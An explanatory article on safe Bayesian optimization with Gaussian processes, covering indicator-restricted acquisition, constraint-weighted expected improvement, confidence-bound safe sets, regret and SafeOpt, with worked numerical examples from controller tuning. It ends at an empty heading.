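# Restricting Bayesian optimization to known safe regions: speed and the risk of local optima

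## What is safe exploration with a Gaussian process?

Safe exploration is the search for the best setting of an unknown system when every setting tried must be safe. It is needed when trials happen in the real world and a bad one does harm. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gives the examples of nerve stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where some patterns would hurt, and robots, which some control settings would damage. Such trials are also slow and expensive, so the search must use few of them. Most methods therefore build on Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial.

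The simplest safe method chooses each trial from the region already known to be safe and uses no trials to widen that region. It can settle quickly, but it can also stop at a local optimum, a setting that is better than its neighbours and worse than some safe setting further away. Other methods deliberately widen the region, which takes trials that may not improve anything.

Khosravi, König and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, tuned the axis of a computer-controlled grinding machine that moves the grinding wheel towards the workpiece. Its controller has a position gain and a velocity gain, numbers that set how strongly the motor reacts to an error in position or speed. Well-chosen gains keep vibration and overshoot (travel past the target) low. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian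 Processes* (2024) lists instability and excessive current among the possible results of bad gains. No formula gives the performance of a pair of gains, so the engineer has to set them, run the machine and measure.

Let x denote the gains and f(x) the performance, which the engineer wants to maximize. A safety function g(x) measures the margin of safety, for instance the permitted overshoot minus the actual overshoot. The input x is safe when g(x) is at least 0. Keeping f and g separate matters because a controller with high gains may follow its target closely on average and still overshoot badly. In some work f and g are the same function, and a setting is safe when its performance stays above a threshold.

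### The model and the search loop

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. The values of f at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and a kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). With the usual kernels, this covariance falls as the inputs move apart, reflecting the assumption that similar gains perform similarly. For example, the squared-exponential kernel is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the two inputs and the lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance.

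After n tests with results y, and with a prior mean of zero, the model gives a predicted mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every untested input:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K holds the covariances among the tested inputs, k(x) holds those between x and the tested inputs, λ is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the results. The variance starts at its prior value, and each test reduces it, most of all near the tested input. *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (Kim, Hong and Lee, 2026) points out that with a fixed kernel the uncertainty depends only on where the tests were, because the results y do not appear in the second formula.

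For example, a Gaussian process over a single gain might have a squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1, a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1. After one noiseless test at gain 0 gives the result 1, the standard deviation is 0.47 at a distance of 0.5 from the test and 0.99, almost its prior value, at a distance of 2.

Bayesian optimization repeats a short loop. It fits the GP to all results so far, finds the input that maximizes the acquisition function (a score computed from μ and σ), tests that input on the real system and adds the result to the data. Finding this input requires only computation on the model. The score has to balance testing where the predicted result is good with testing where the model is still uncertain.

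The upper confidence bound (UCB) does this by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)

A larger β sends the search further into unknown territory. Expected improvement (EI) is the average amount by which a test would beat the best value so far, f⁺, with a result below f⁺ counting as zero improvement. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, give its closed form for minimisation. For maximisation it reads

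EI(x) = (μ(x) − f⁺) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − f⁺)/σ(x)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. In the example f⁺ is 1. At a distance of 1 from the test, μ is 0.61 and σ is 0.80, so UCB with β = 2 comes to 2.20. EI comes to −0.39 × 0.31 + 0.80 × 0.35, or about 0.16. The predicted mean there is worse than the value in hand, and the whole attraction of the input lies in its uncertainty.

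| Distance from the test | μ | σ | UCB, β = 2 | EI | Lower bound μ − 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.82 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 0.16 | −0.98 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 2.12 | 0.10 | −1.85 |

UCB peaks at a distance of about 1.27, so an ordinary search would test there next. This is a problem on a machine. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) observe in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* that the informative tests in Bayesian optimization typically lie far from the original controller, which often leads to unstable controllers and system failures early in the search.

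### Constrained optimization and safe optimization

The formula "maximise f(x) subject to g(x) ≥ 0" describes two different problems. In constrained optimization, only the final answer has to satisfy the condition, and tests that violate it during the search carry no extra penalty. In safe optimization, every test has to satisfy it.

*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) makes the same distinction between feasibility constraints and safety constraints. A setting that violates a feasibility constraint is of no practical use, but trying it has no serious consequences. Violating a safety constraint breaks equipment or harms a person. The survey also covers cases in between by setting a budget, the number of failures allowed. The budget may be large when a failure is fairly harmless, such as a crashed computer simulation, but it is often zero when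 a patient or an expensive machine is at risk.

Safe exploration and constrained optimization are easy to confuse because authors call both "safe". Gelbart, Snoek and Adams worked on constrained optimization, and their acquisition function multiplies EI by the probability that the constraints hold. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) note in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* that this method may test unsafe parameters. Khosravi and colleagues used the same kind of score for the grinding machine. They chose the initial gains by a design that spreads points over the whole range, and on the real machine they added a penalty for gains close to the critical ones. This makes unsafe tests less likely but doesn't rule them out, so under the stricter meaning of "safe" their method is constrained optimization, although the paper's title includes the words "safety-aware".

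### How a search can know that an untested setting is safe

A strictly safe search must start from a safe seed, which is an input or set of inputs known to be safe before the search begins. A safe seed for a controller is seldom hard to find, because an engineer can usually use a simulation or experience to choose gains that are safe but perform poorly.

It also needs a reason to think that safety extends beyond the seed. One such reason is a Lipschitz constant L, a cap on how fast a function can change:

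|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Suppose the current gain keeps overshoot at least 10 percentage points below the limit, and this margin can change by at most 4 points per unit of gain. Then we can tell without testing that every gain within 2.5 units of the current one is safe. Because measurements are noisy, the rule uses a lower confidence bound on the margin at the current gain instead of the measured value.

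A search can also certify inputs as safe without the Lipschitz constant L, by fitting a GP to g and requiring the lower bound μ(x) − βσ(x) to be at least 0. Berkenkamp and co-workers did this on their quadrotor, with β = 2, to avoid having to tune the Lipschitz constant as well. Suppose performance is also the safety measure in the worked example, with a threshold of 0. The lower bound then stays above 0 up to a distance of 0.47, so the UCB peak at 1.27 is well outside the certified region.

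The safe set consists of the inputs that the current model classifies as safe. It can grow after any test, because σ falls nearby or a good result raises μ. It also depends on the model's assumptions. If they are right, the true value at a given input falls below a bound with β = 2 about 2.3% of the time. A search relies on many such bounds, so the chance that at least one fails is higher, and the 2.3% figure doesn't hold if the kernel is wrong or L is too small.

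*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that most applications set β to 2 or 3, because theoretical formulas for β tend to be conservative and to require quantities that nobody knows for a real machine. The review judges that such values often invalidate the formal guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. It also cites one application that reported safety violations caused by badly chosen GP parameters.

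According to the same September 2026 review, safe methods share a general structure: they determine the safe set, maximise an acquisition function inside it, test the chosen input, and repeat with the new data. They differ in how they certify inputs as safe and how they explore. The restricted search uses an ordinary acquisition function such as EI or UCB, with no reward for enlarging the safe set, whereas SafeOpt, by Sui and colleagues, also selects tests that could enlarge it. Of the 110 papers in the review that tuned controllers or robots directly on hardware, only 16 used safe exploration, while 57 used Bayesian optimization without any extension.

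### Which optimum, and which regret

Whether a safe search has succeeded depends on what one compares it with. Three different optima can serve, and they may lie far apart.

Suppose a machine has a gain that can be set between 0 and 10. Gains up to 5 are safe, gains between 5 and 7 make the machine resonate dangerously, and gains from 7 upwards are safe again. The search started at 2 and has certified the range from 1 to 3 as safe. The best input in this current safe set is a gain of 3, with a performance of 0.6. A gain of 4.5 would give 0.8, and the search could reach it by gradually extending the certified range. The best safe gain overall is 8, with a performance of 1.0.

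The gain of 8 is the global safe optimum, but a search that starts at 2 and uses the Lipschitz rule cannot reach it. From a gain below 5, the rule certifies everything within some distance as safe, so a range that extended to 8 would also include the unsafe gains between 5 and 7. When two or more gains are being tuned, there may be a safe path around the unsafe region, but this is not guaranteed.

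Sui and colleagues turned this into a definition. Suppose tests can determine g only to within an error ε. From a set S of safe inputs, one step of reasoning can then certify

R(S) = S together with every x for which some x′ in S has g(x′) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0

Repeating the step from the safe seed until it adds no new inputs gives the final set. The best input in this set is the safely reachable optimum, which is the gain of 4.5 in the example if ε is small. No method that knows g only to this accuracy and extends safety using L alone can certify any input outside this set as safe. Sui and colleagues therefore measured their algorithms against the reachable optimum, as did Berkenkamp and co-workers later, with several safety functions at once. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still uses essentially the same construction, with a distance derived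 from the kernel.

A search may not reach every reachable point. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) warns that a search with a poor initial set and conservative exploration may never leave its starting region, and will then converge to the best point in the region it has explored. In the example, that would be the gain of 3.

Regret puts a number on the shortfall. For a target value f*, the regret of test t is f* − f(xₜ). Simple regret is the smallest of these gaps so far, and so measures the best input tested. Cumulative regret is the sum of the gaps over all tests. Stenger and colleagues recommend cumulative regret when the machine is tuned during production, where every poor setting costs something, and simple regret when only the final setting counts. (Their simple regret refers to the setting that the method recommends at the end. Under noise this may differ from the best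 one tested, and Kim, Hong and Lee call the gap at the recommended setting inference regret.)

Simple regret and cumulative regret can rank the same searches differently. Suppose one search tests the gain of 3 from the start and stays there, at a performance of 0.6. Another spends ten tests at a performance of 0.3 while it widens the safe set, then stays at the reachable optimum of 0.8. Measured against that optimum, the first search's simple regret stays at 0.2, while the second's is zero from its eleventh test. The first search has lower cumulative regret until test 25, when both totals equal 5. Measured against the global safe optimum of 1.0, the simple regret of both searches always stays above zero.

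## What does multiplying by a safe-region indicator do, and does it keep the search safe?

The indicator-restricted rule multiplies an ordinary acquisition function by 1 inside the safe set and by 0 outside it, then tests the input with the highest product. It is a stricter form of the acquisition function that Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014) proposed for constrained optimization in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, which uses a probability as the weight and so may test unsafe inputs. If the model of the safety function is right, the indicator keeps each test safe with a chosen probability. However, the chance of at least one unsafe test can grow with the number of tests, so the protection is much weaker over a long run.

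### Constraint-weighted expected improvement

Gelbart and colleagues start from a company that wants a low-calorie version of a popular cookie. The company minimises calories, and at least 95% of tasters must like the recipe. Tasters disagree with each other and with themselves, so no number of taste tests can make the company certain that a recipe meets the condition. The authors therefore ask for a probability instead:

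Pr(g(x) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here the user chooses δ, and 1 − δ is the required confidence. If there are several constraints, each can have its own δ, and the final solution must satisfy every constraint.

The acquisition function follows from the definition of EI. A recipe that tasters reject is no improvement, however few calories it has, so an infeasible result counts as zero. If the models of f and g are independent, the expected improvement then splits into a product:

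a(x) = EI(x) · Pr(g(x) ≥ 0)

With several constraints, the method multiplies all their probabilities together. Suppose one input has an EI of 0.50 and a 40% chance of being feasible, and another has an EI of 0.15 and a 99% chance. Their scores are 0.20 and about 0.15, so the method tests the first input, even though it has a 60% chance of violating the constraint and giving the cookie company a bad batch.

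The confidence level 1 − δ determines which inputs meet the probabilistic constraint, and so which can supply the best value so far, f⁺, and which the method may return at the end. It does not limit which inputs the method tests. Early in a search, there may be no input that meets the constraint. EI then has no f⁺ to improve on, so the method ignores the objective and tests wherever the constraints are most likely to hold. It stays in that region until a test there succeeds or the probability drops below that of another region. This is a reasonable way to find a first acceptable recipe, but on a machine each failed test could do damage.

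The weight does become a 0/1 indicator when the constraint is fully known beforehand. For example, a chemist may know that certain combinations of reagents explode. Gelbart and colleagues suggest giving the method this knowledge as a noise-free function that marks each mixture as valid or invalid. The probability that a mixture is valid is then exactly 0 or 1, so the method never tests a forbidden mixture. Unlike a safe set, which grows as tests come in, this allowed region is fixed before the search starts.

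The paper's first experiment uses the Branin-Hoo function, a standard two-variable test function with three equally good minima, and adds a disk-shaped constraint that excludes two of them. The method could evaluate the objective and the constraint separately, and the required confidence was 99%. After 33 objective and 17 constraint evaluations, its best input was (3.01, 2.36), close to the true minimum at (3.14, 2.28). The objective value there was 0.48, compared with 0.40 at the true minimum. This is a single illustrative run, and the paper does not report how many of the tested inputs were infeasible.

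The other experiments tune software. In one, the method chose five settings of a topic model, a program that sorts the words of a text collection into themes, under a constraint that kept each theme to relatively few words. Over five runs, it did clearly better than ordinary Bayesian optimization that recorded the worst possible value for every violation. The authors suggest that a GP has difficulty modelling the abrupt jumps such penalties create. They found the same with a neural network for reading handwritten digits, which had to have fewer than a million weights and whose training sometimes diverged. The last experiment tuned a sampling algorithm that had to pass standard convergence checks. After 50 iterations, the tuned algorithm produced about 97,000 effective samples in a fixed computing time, against 1,100 with a typical configuration. In all of these experiments, a violation only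 wasted some computing time, so they provide no evidence about safe exploration.

### The chicken-and-egg pathology

For the cookie, counting calories is quick, while a taste test takes a lot of work. A taste test would be wasted on a recipe that turns out to have too many calories, so Gelbart and colleagues let the method evaluate the objective and the constraint separately. They show that choosing between the two by computing the expected improvement from each measurement on its own stops the search from exploring.

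Suppose the company has one acceptable recipe and a large range of untried ones. For an untried recipe, the probability that tasters like it might be 50%, and the required confidence 95%. Counting its calories leaves the 50% unchanged, so the recipe cannot qualify as the new best. A taste test alone cannot make it the new best either, because its calorie count is still an estimate, and the model does not predict that it will beat the current best. Since an improvement requires good results from both measurements, each one scores close to zero on its own, and the region stays unexplored. This has been called a "chicken and egg" pathology.

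Looking several measurements ahead would solve the problem, but the computation is generally intractable. Gelbart and colleagues instead use the joint score a(x) to choose the input, as if they were going to measure both functions there. They then decide which function to measure by estimating which measurement would give the most information about the optimum's location per unit of cost. The problem rarely comes up on a machine, because one run usually gives both the performance and the safety margin.

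### From the weight to the indicator

To get the hard version, we apply the confidence requirement to every test instead of only to the final solution:

a(x) = EI(x) · 1[Pr(g(x) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ]

The indicator 1[…] is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The input with a 40% chance of being feasible now scores 0, whatever its EI.

Gelbart and colleagues did not propose this rule, and later authors do not credit them with it. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) groups Gelbart and colleagues' method with those that let a search violate constraints along the way. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) and *Failure-averse Active Learning for Physics-constrained Systems* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2021) note that this kind of weighting does not keep unsafe inputs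 out of the search. The weighting is also older than the 2014 paper. Lee and colleagues trace it to Schonlau and co-authors, and Gelbart and colleagues credit a version of it to Snoek's 2013 doctoral thesis.

Papers that use the hard rule reach it from other starting points. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) starts from ordinary UCB and searches for its maximum only within the safe set, a rule known as SAFE-UCB. The aim was a method for problems with more parameters, because SafeOpt needs a grid over all inputs to work out which safe inputs could enlarge the safe set. The paper also considers the standard deviation as the score, which would be closer to SafeOpt, but UCB did slightly better in its numerical experiments. Another line of work comes from safe active learning, where the aim is to model a machine rather than optimise it.

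### One iteration, step by step

Suppose that in the single-gain example from the previous section, a noiseless test at gain 0 gave a performance of 1 and a safety margin of 1. Performance and margin have separate models with the same settings as before. Gains must be at least 0, and δ is 0.05.

The search first computes μ and σ of the margin for every candidate gain, then uses them to calculate the probability that the gain is safe. At a gain of 0.5 this probability is 97%, so the indicator is 1. At a gain of 1 it is 78%, so the indicator is 0. The probability falls to 95% at a gain of 0.56, which is the edge of the safe set.

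It then computes EI from the model of performance, which gives 0.13 at a gain of 0.5 and 0.16 at a gain of 1. Multiplying by the indicator leaves the first value unchanged and sets the second to 0. Without a restriction, EI would peak at a gain of 0.89. EI is still rising at the edge of the safe set, so the rule selects a gain of 0.56. The table compares this choice with those of other rules in the same situation.

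| Rule | Gain it tests next | Chance of a violation under the model |
|---|---|---|
| EI alone | 0.89 | 18% |
| Constraint-weighted EI | 0.68 | 10% |
| Indicator, δ = 0.05 | 0.56 | 5% |
| Indicator, δ = 0.01 | 0.41 | 1% |
| Indicator, δ = 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.1% |

Finally, the engineer runs the machine at a gain of 0.56, measures performance and margin, and adds both to the data. If the margin there is 0.9, the safe set doubles, reaching a gain of 1.13. If the margin is only 0.3, it reaches about 0.70. The rule selected the edge because EI was highest there, and the larger safe set was a by-product.

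The safe set can also be empty. With noisy measurements, the computed probability may fall below 1 − δ even at the seed, which the engineer knows is safe. Gelbart and colleagues would then run their feasibility search, but a strictly safe method cannot. Bottero and colleagues start with the seed in the safe set and never remove an input from it. Another option is to test very close to a point known to be safe.

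### The same safe set as a confidence bound

The indicator and the lower confidence bound look like different ways of certifying an input. For a Gaussian posterior they are the same. If the model gives g(x) a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Pr(g(x) ≥ 0) = Φ(μ/σ)

The requirement Φ(μ/σ) ≥ 1 − δ is equivalent to μ/σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), because Φ is increasing. Writing β for Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), we get

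μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0

Berkenkamp and co-workers used this condition in their quadrotor experiments. A δ of 0.05 corresponds to a β of 1.64, a δ of 0.01 to 2.33 and a δ of 0.001 to 3.09. With β = 0, the search accepts any input that has at least a 50% chance of being safe.

Li and colleagues state the same equivalence for several independent constraints. If each of J constraints must hold with probability 1 − δ, an input in the safe set satisfies all of them with probability at least (1 − δ)^J. With each constraint at 95%, this bound is about 90% for two constraints and 77% for five. An engineer who wants 95% overall therefore has to require a higher probability for each constraint.

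The equivalence fails when the posterior isn't Gaussian. The taste tests in the cookie example produce counts of people, so Gelbart and colleagues have to approximate the resulting distribution by sampling. They also average over many plausible kernel settings, which makes the prediction a mixture of Gaussians. In both cases one can still compare the probability with 1 − δ, but no single formula μ − βσ replaces that comparison.

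An indicator-restricted search and a method that deliberately widens the safe region can use the same safe set and differ only in how they choose the next test within it. The original SafeOpt uses a Lipschitz constant to determine the safe set instead. UCB also contains a β, which need not equal the β in the safety condition.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying by 0 excludes an input only if some safe input has a positive score. EI is never negative, but UCB can be. Suppose an engineer defines performance as minus the tracking error, so every real controller scores below 0. If the best UCB in the safe set were −0.3, every input outside the set would score higher, with a product of 0, and the search would pick a gain outside it.

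Multiplying by the probability of safety has the same problem. A UCB of −0.3 becomes −0.297 at an input that is 99% likely to be safe and −0.03 at one that is 10% likely to be safe, so the more dangerous input scores higher. Late in a search, even EI may round to zero at every safe input and tie with the zeros outside the safe region.

The remedy is to drop the product and take the maximum over the safe set S alone:

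next input = the x in S with the highest score

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* writes its rule as a score multiplied by an indicator for the safe region S. Assigning a score of minus infinity to every point outside S has the same effect.

The product is also hard to maximise. Many programs maximise an acquisition function by gradient ascent, which starts at some point and repeatedly steps uphill. Outside the safe set, the product and its gradient are 0 everywhere, so a search that starts there never moves. Inside the set, the gradient doesn't indicate how close the edge is. In the worked example, the gradient at 0.56 still points towards higher gains, but the next step leaves the safe set and the product drops to 0.

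Li and colleagues avoid gradients by computing the model's predictions for a fixed pool of candidates and choosing the best safe one. The pool can hold tens or even hundreds of thousands of inputs. This works for a few parameters, but a grid with ten values for each of six parameters already has a million points. Another solution is to use an optimiser that accepts constraints, because it treats the score and the safety condition as separate functions.

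Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization*, replace the cliff with a smooth slope. Their method adds a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as an input approaches the edge from inside. For maximisation, and with g(x) ≥ 0 meaning safe, the score is

UCB(x) + (1/c) · log(μ_g(x) − βσ_g(x))

Here μ_g and σ_g belong to the safety function, and c controls how steep the barrier is. With several constraints, each adds its own logarithm. A large c leaves the score almost unchanged until the input is very close to the edge of the safe set. If we add the same barrier to EI in the worked example, with c = 100, the next test moves from 0.56 to about 0.49. The optimiser has to start from a safe input because the logarithm is undefined outside the safe set.

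For q constraints, Wang, Li and co-authors derive that the barrier lowers the acquisition score achieved by at most q/c, or 0.02 with two constraints and c = 100. The derivation uses a duality argument from convex optimization, but acquisition functions are rarely convex. They tend to have several peaks, and the argument does not show that the optimiser has found the highest one.

The paper also has a problem with a sign. It defines an input as safe when its constraint value is at most 0, but prints the safety condition as μ − βσ ≤ 0, which admits any input that might be safe, including most inputs about which the model has no information. A cautious condition would be μ + βσ ≤ 0, and the formula above uses an equivalent one. It is unclear which version the experiments used.

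Those experiments ran in simulators, with 20 repetitions of 100 tests for each method. The first task was to swing a pendulum upright on a moving cart. Every setting the barrier method suggested was feasible, compared with 89% for an evolutionary algorithm and 55% for random search, and it reached the lowest cost. The second task was adaptive cruise control in a driving simulator. The barrier method again reached the lowest cost, but its share of feasible tests fell to 90.33%, compared with 67% for the evolutionary algorithm and 12% for random search. Wang, Li and co-authors attribute infeasible tests in this task to noise in the simulator and a mismatch between the model and the simulated car.

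### One safe test and a hundred safe tests

With δ = 0.05, each test can have up to a 5% chance of a violation under the model. Some tests will be well inside the safe set, where the risk is much lower. But a search may keep testing at the 5% limit because the acquisition function is often highest at the edge of the safe set, as in the worked example. If 100 independent tests are all at the limit, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and the expected number of violations is five.

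An engineer who cares about the whole run has to divide the permitted risk among the tests. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. To keep the total risk over 100 tests below 10%, it is therefore enough to set δ = 0.1/100 = 0.001 for each. Lee and colleagues state this as a theorem. For N tests and a total risk of γ, they set

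β = Φ⁻¹(1 − γ/N)

In this case β rises from 1.64 to 3.09, which shrinks the safe set. In the worked example, the set's initial edge moves from 0.56 to 0.32. A longer run requires an even wider bound, but β grows slowly, reaching 3.72 for 1,000 tests at the same total risk.

The theorem assumes that the model is correct, and Lee and colleagues' own simulation shows how much this matters. They learned a function of two inputs when about 28% of the input space was unsafe. Each run began with 10 tests spread over the whole space, two or three of which failed, and continued with 20 tests that the method chose. They set the total risk of failure for those 20 tests to 0.1%, or one run in a thousand. Five of the ten runs had no further failures, and the average was 0.5 per run, so the other five must have had exactly one each. The likely reason is that ten initial tests are too few to fit the model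 of the safety function accurately.

The method of Lee and colleagues still failed much less often than their benchmark, an earlier safe active learning algorithm that averaged 6.7 failures in 20 tests and failed at least once in each of its ten runs. But the comparison is uneven. The benchmark could not run at the same strict safety level, because with so few initial tests it would have had almost no points it was allowed to test. It also ended with a more accurate model of the target function, with a mean squared error of 0.001 against 0.0023, because it tested freely in the unsafe region. And the method of Lee and colleagues is not a pure indicator-restricted rule, because part of its score rewards tests near the edge of the safe set.

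Bottero and colleagues use a stronger kind of guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every input in the safe set is truly safe, at every iteration, however long the search runs. This covers all certified inputs, including those that the search never tests. They obtain it with

βₙ = B + R √(2(ln(e/δ) + γₙ))

where B is an upper limit on how complex the unknown function can be, measured by a norm that belongs to the kernel, R limits the size of the noise, and γₙ is the most information that n tests could provide about the function. The bound widens as n grows. It does not require the safety function to be a random draw from the GP, but someone has to supply B, and the guarantee fails if B is too small.

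Such formulas can produce very large values. The barrier method's theory uses an older formula, β = √(2B² + 300γ ln³(N/δ)). For 100 tests, δ = 0.1 and an information term γ of just 1, β exceeds 314. In the worked example, the safe set would then end at a gain of 0.003, which would protect the machine by keeping the search very close to its seed.

### Two restricted rules on a fuel system

The indicator-restricted rule has a history on real machines, mostly through safe active learning. The method comes from *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2015), by Schreiter and co-authors. Its purpose is to build a model of a machine such as a combustion engine or a gas turbine from a limited number of measurements, without running the machine in a critical state. Each test goes to the input where the model of the machine's output is most uncertain, among the inputs that a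 second model considers safe:

maximise σ_f(x) subject to μ_g(x) − βσ_g(x) ≥ 0

This is the indicator-restricted rule with the standard deviation as its score. The paper maximises entropy, which gives the same choice for a Gaussian. Each test reduces the uncertainty around it, so the tests spread out over the whole safe set.

In a dissertation at the University of Siegen (2019), Mark Schillinger adapted the method to optimization. The safety condition stays the same, but the score becomes a confidence bound on a loss that the search tries to minimise:

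minimise μ_f(x) − κσ_f(x) subject to μ_g(x) − βσ_g(x) ≥ 0

Minimising this bound on the loss is the same as maximising UCB on the negative loss, so the method is a form of SAFE-UCB. The survey by Kim and colleagues describes it as fundamentally the same as safe active learning, apart from the score. As κ grows, the mean matters less and the rule approaches safe active learning. With κ near 0, the search tests wherever the predicted loss is lowest.

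Schillinger compared the two methods on the high-pressure fuel system of a car. Each method tuned the two gains of the controller that makes the fuel pressure follow a changing target. The loss was high if the pressure missed the target or if the controller drove the pump erratically. A pair of gains counted as infeasible if the pressure exceeded its maximum or if the loss exceeded a set limit. The loss limit was meant to save measuring time, so not every infeasible test was dangerous.

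Several choices made the search more cautious. The prior mean of the safety function was −1, so the model predicted that untested gains were unsafe. A test that violated the limits entered the data as a fixed negative margin. Schillinger set κ to 3, well above the minimum of 0.56 that simulations had suggested for good exploration, and chose β in simulations to keep violations rare.

Each method made 2 or 3 infeasible tests out of 50 (about 4 to 6%). All were close to the boundary, and Schillinger considered them not very critical. For most of the run, the optimising rule found gains with a lower loss, and it needed fewer tests to find them. Its tests were scattered at first and later gathered around the expected optimum. Safe active learning kept spreading its tests and ended with a better map of the feasible region. One would expect this trade-off from the two scores, but the evidence comes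 from a single two-parameter task.

The same dissertation shows that the safety of both methods is most vulnerable to errors in the safety model's lengthscale, which determines how far the safe set extends from a tested input. Schillinger found that fitting the lengthscale to only a few measurements often makes it much too large. The modeled safety function is then smoother than the true one, and the safe set can reach far into the unsafe region. In the worked example, doubling the lengthscale doubles the initial safe range from 0.56 to 1.12 without any new evidence.

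Schillinger's remedy was to start with a cautious lengthscale of about a quarter of each input's range. This value comes from considering that the safe region might lie at the low end of the range, in the middle or at the high end. In two of these three cases, the safety function rises through zero once, so the average is 2/3 upward crossings. For a GP with a squared-exponential kernel, the expected number of upward crossings over a range Δx is Δx/(2πℓ). Setting this equal to 2/3 gives ℓ ≈ Δx/4.

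In another experiment, modelling fuel pressure as a function of engine speed and pump setting, Schillinger kept the lengthscale at this value for the first five measurements. The program could then fit it to the data, up to a quarter of the range until it had 10 measurements and up to half the range until it had 20. With β = 2.33, two runs of 25 measurements averaged 0.5 infeasible measurements per run. When the program instead learned the lengthscale from five initial measurements and never revised it, it made many infeasible measurements and ended with a poor model. Using 20 initial measurements gave the fewest infeasible ones but left only five for the method to choose, and the model was again poor.

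Schillinger gives no guarantee that the optimising rule finds the optimum, because the safety condition may keep it from getting there.

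## How do confidence-bound methods widen the safe region?

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses some of its tests on inputs that could enlarge the safe set, even when those inputs perform poorly. Under certain assumptions, this exploration guarantees that it comes close to the safely reachable optimum within a bounded number of tests, which the indicator-restricted rule does not guarantee. According to Stenger and colleagues, SafeOpt's use of confidence bounds is still the most popular way to find the safe set. A later method, StageOpt, widens the safe region first and then runs an indicator-restricted search inside it.

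### One iteration of SafeOpt

The original algorithm uses one function f for both performance and safety, so an input x is safe when f(x) is at least a threshold h. It works on a finite list of inputs, such as a grid of gains, and needs a safe seed and a Lipschitz constant L.

Each iteration begins with a confidence interval for every input, which runs from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x). SafeOpt intersects this interval with all earlier intervals for the same input:

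C(x) = the previous C(x) ∩ [μ(x) − βσ(x), μ(x) + βσ(x)]

After each test, SafeOpt keeps only the overlap between the previous interval and the model's new one. If the interval was 0.2 to 0.6 and the model now gives 0.1 to 0.5, SafeOpt keeps 0.2 to 0.5. The lower end of C(x), low(x), therefore never falls and the upper end, up(x), never rises, so the safe set cannot shrink. For the seed, the interval starts as everything from h upwards, which keeps the seed in the safe set even after an unlucky measurement.

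SafeOpt then updates the safe set with the Lipschitz rule:

S = every x′ for which some x in the previous S has low(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

Within S it looks for two kinds of useful input. The potential maximisers are those that could still be the best:

M = every x in S with up(x) ≥ the highest lower bound in S

Any other input in S is certainly worse than the one with the highest lower bound, provided the intervals are right. The expanders are inputs whose test could certify something new:

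G = every x in S for which some x′ outside S has up(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

This is the same condition as for the safe set, but with the upper bound instead of the lower one. It is deliberately optimistic because it shows what a test could certify if the result were as good as the model allows.

Finally, SafeOpt tests the input in M or G with the widest interval:

next input = the x in M ∪ G with the largest up(x) − low(x)

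Suppose the possible gains are whole numbers, the threshold is 0 and performance changes by at most 0.4 per unit of gain. Gains 1, 2 and 3 are in the safe set.

| Gain | low | up | Width | Potential maximiser | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | no | no |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 | no | yes |

Gain 3 cannot be the best, because its upper bound of 0.50 is below the 0.55 that gain 2 is sure to reach. But if gain 3's performance turned out to be 0.50, gain 4's would be at least 0.10, which is safe. SafeOpt therefore tests gain 3. An indicator-restricted search with UCB would test gain 2, which has the highest upper bound.

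SafeOpt no longer considers gain 1. Safe active learning, which tests the most uncertain input in the whole safe set, would eventually return to it. Berkenkamp and colleagues consider that wasteful for optimization, because it means learning the entire function instead of only the parts that matter. They also explain that SafeOpt begins almost entirely with expansion, because the widest intervals usually lie at the edge of the safe set. Once results near the edge approach the threshold, it alternates between expanding the set and refining its estimate of the best input.

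The user can stop when every interval in M and G is narrower than some accuracy ε. SafeOpt then recommends the safe input with the highest lower bound.

### The guarantee

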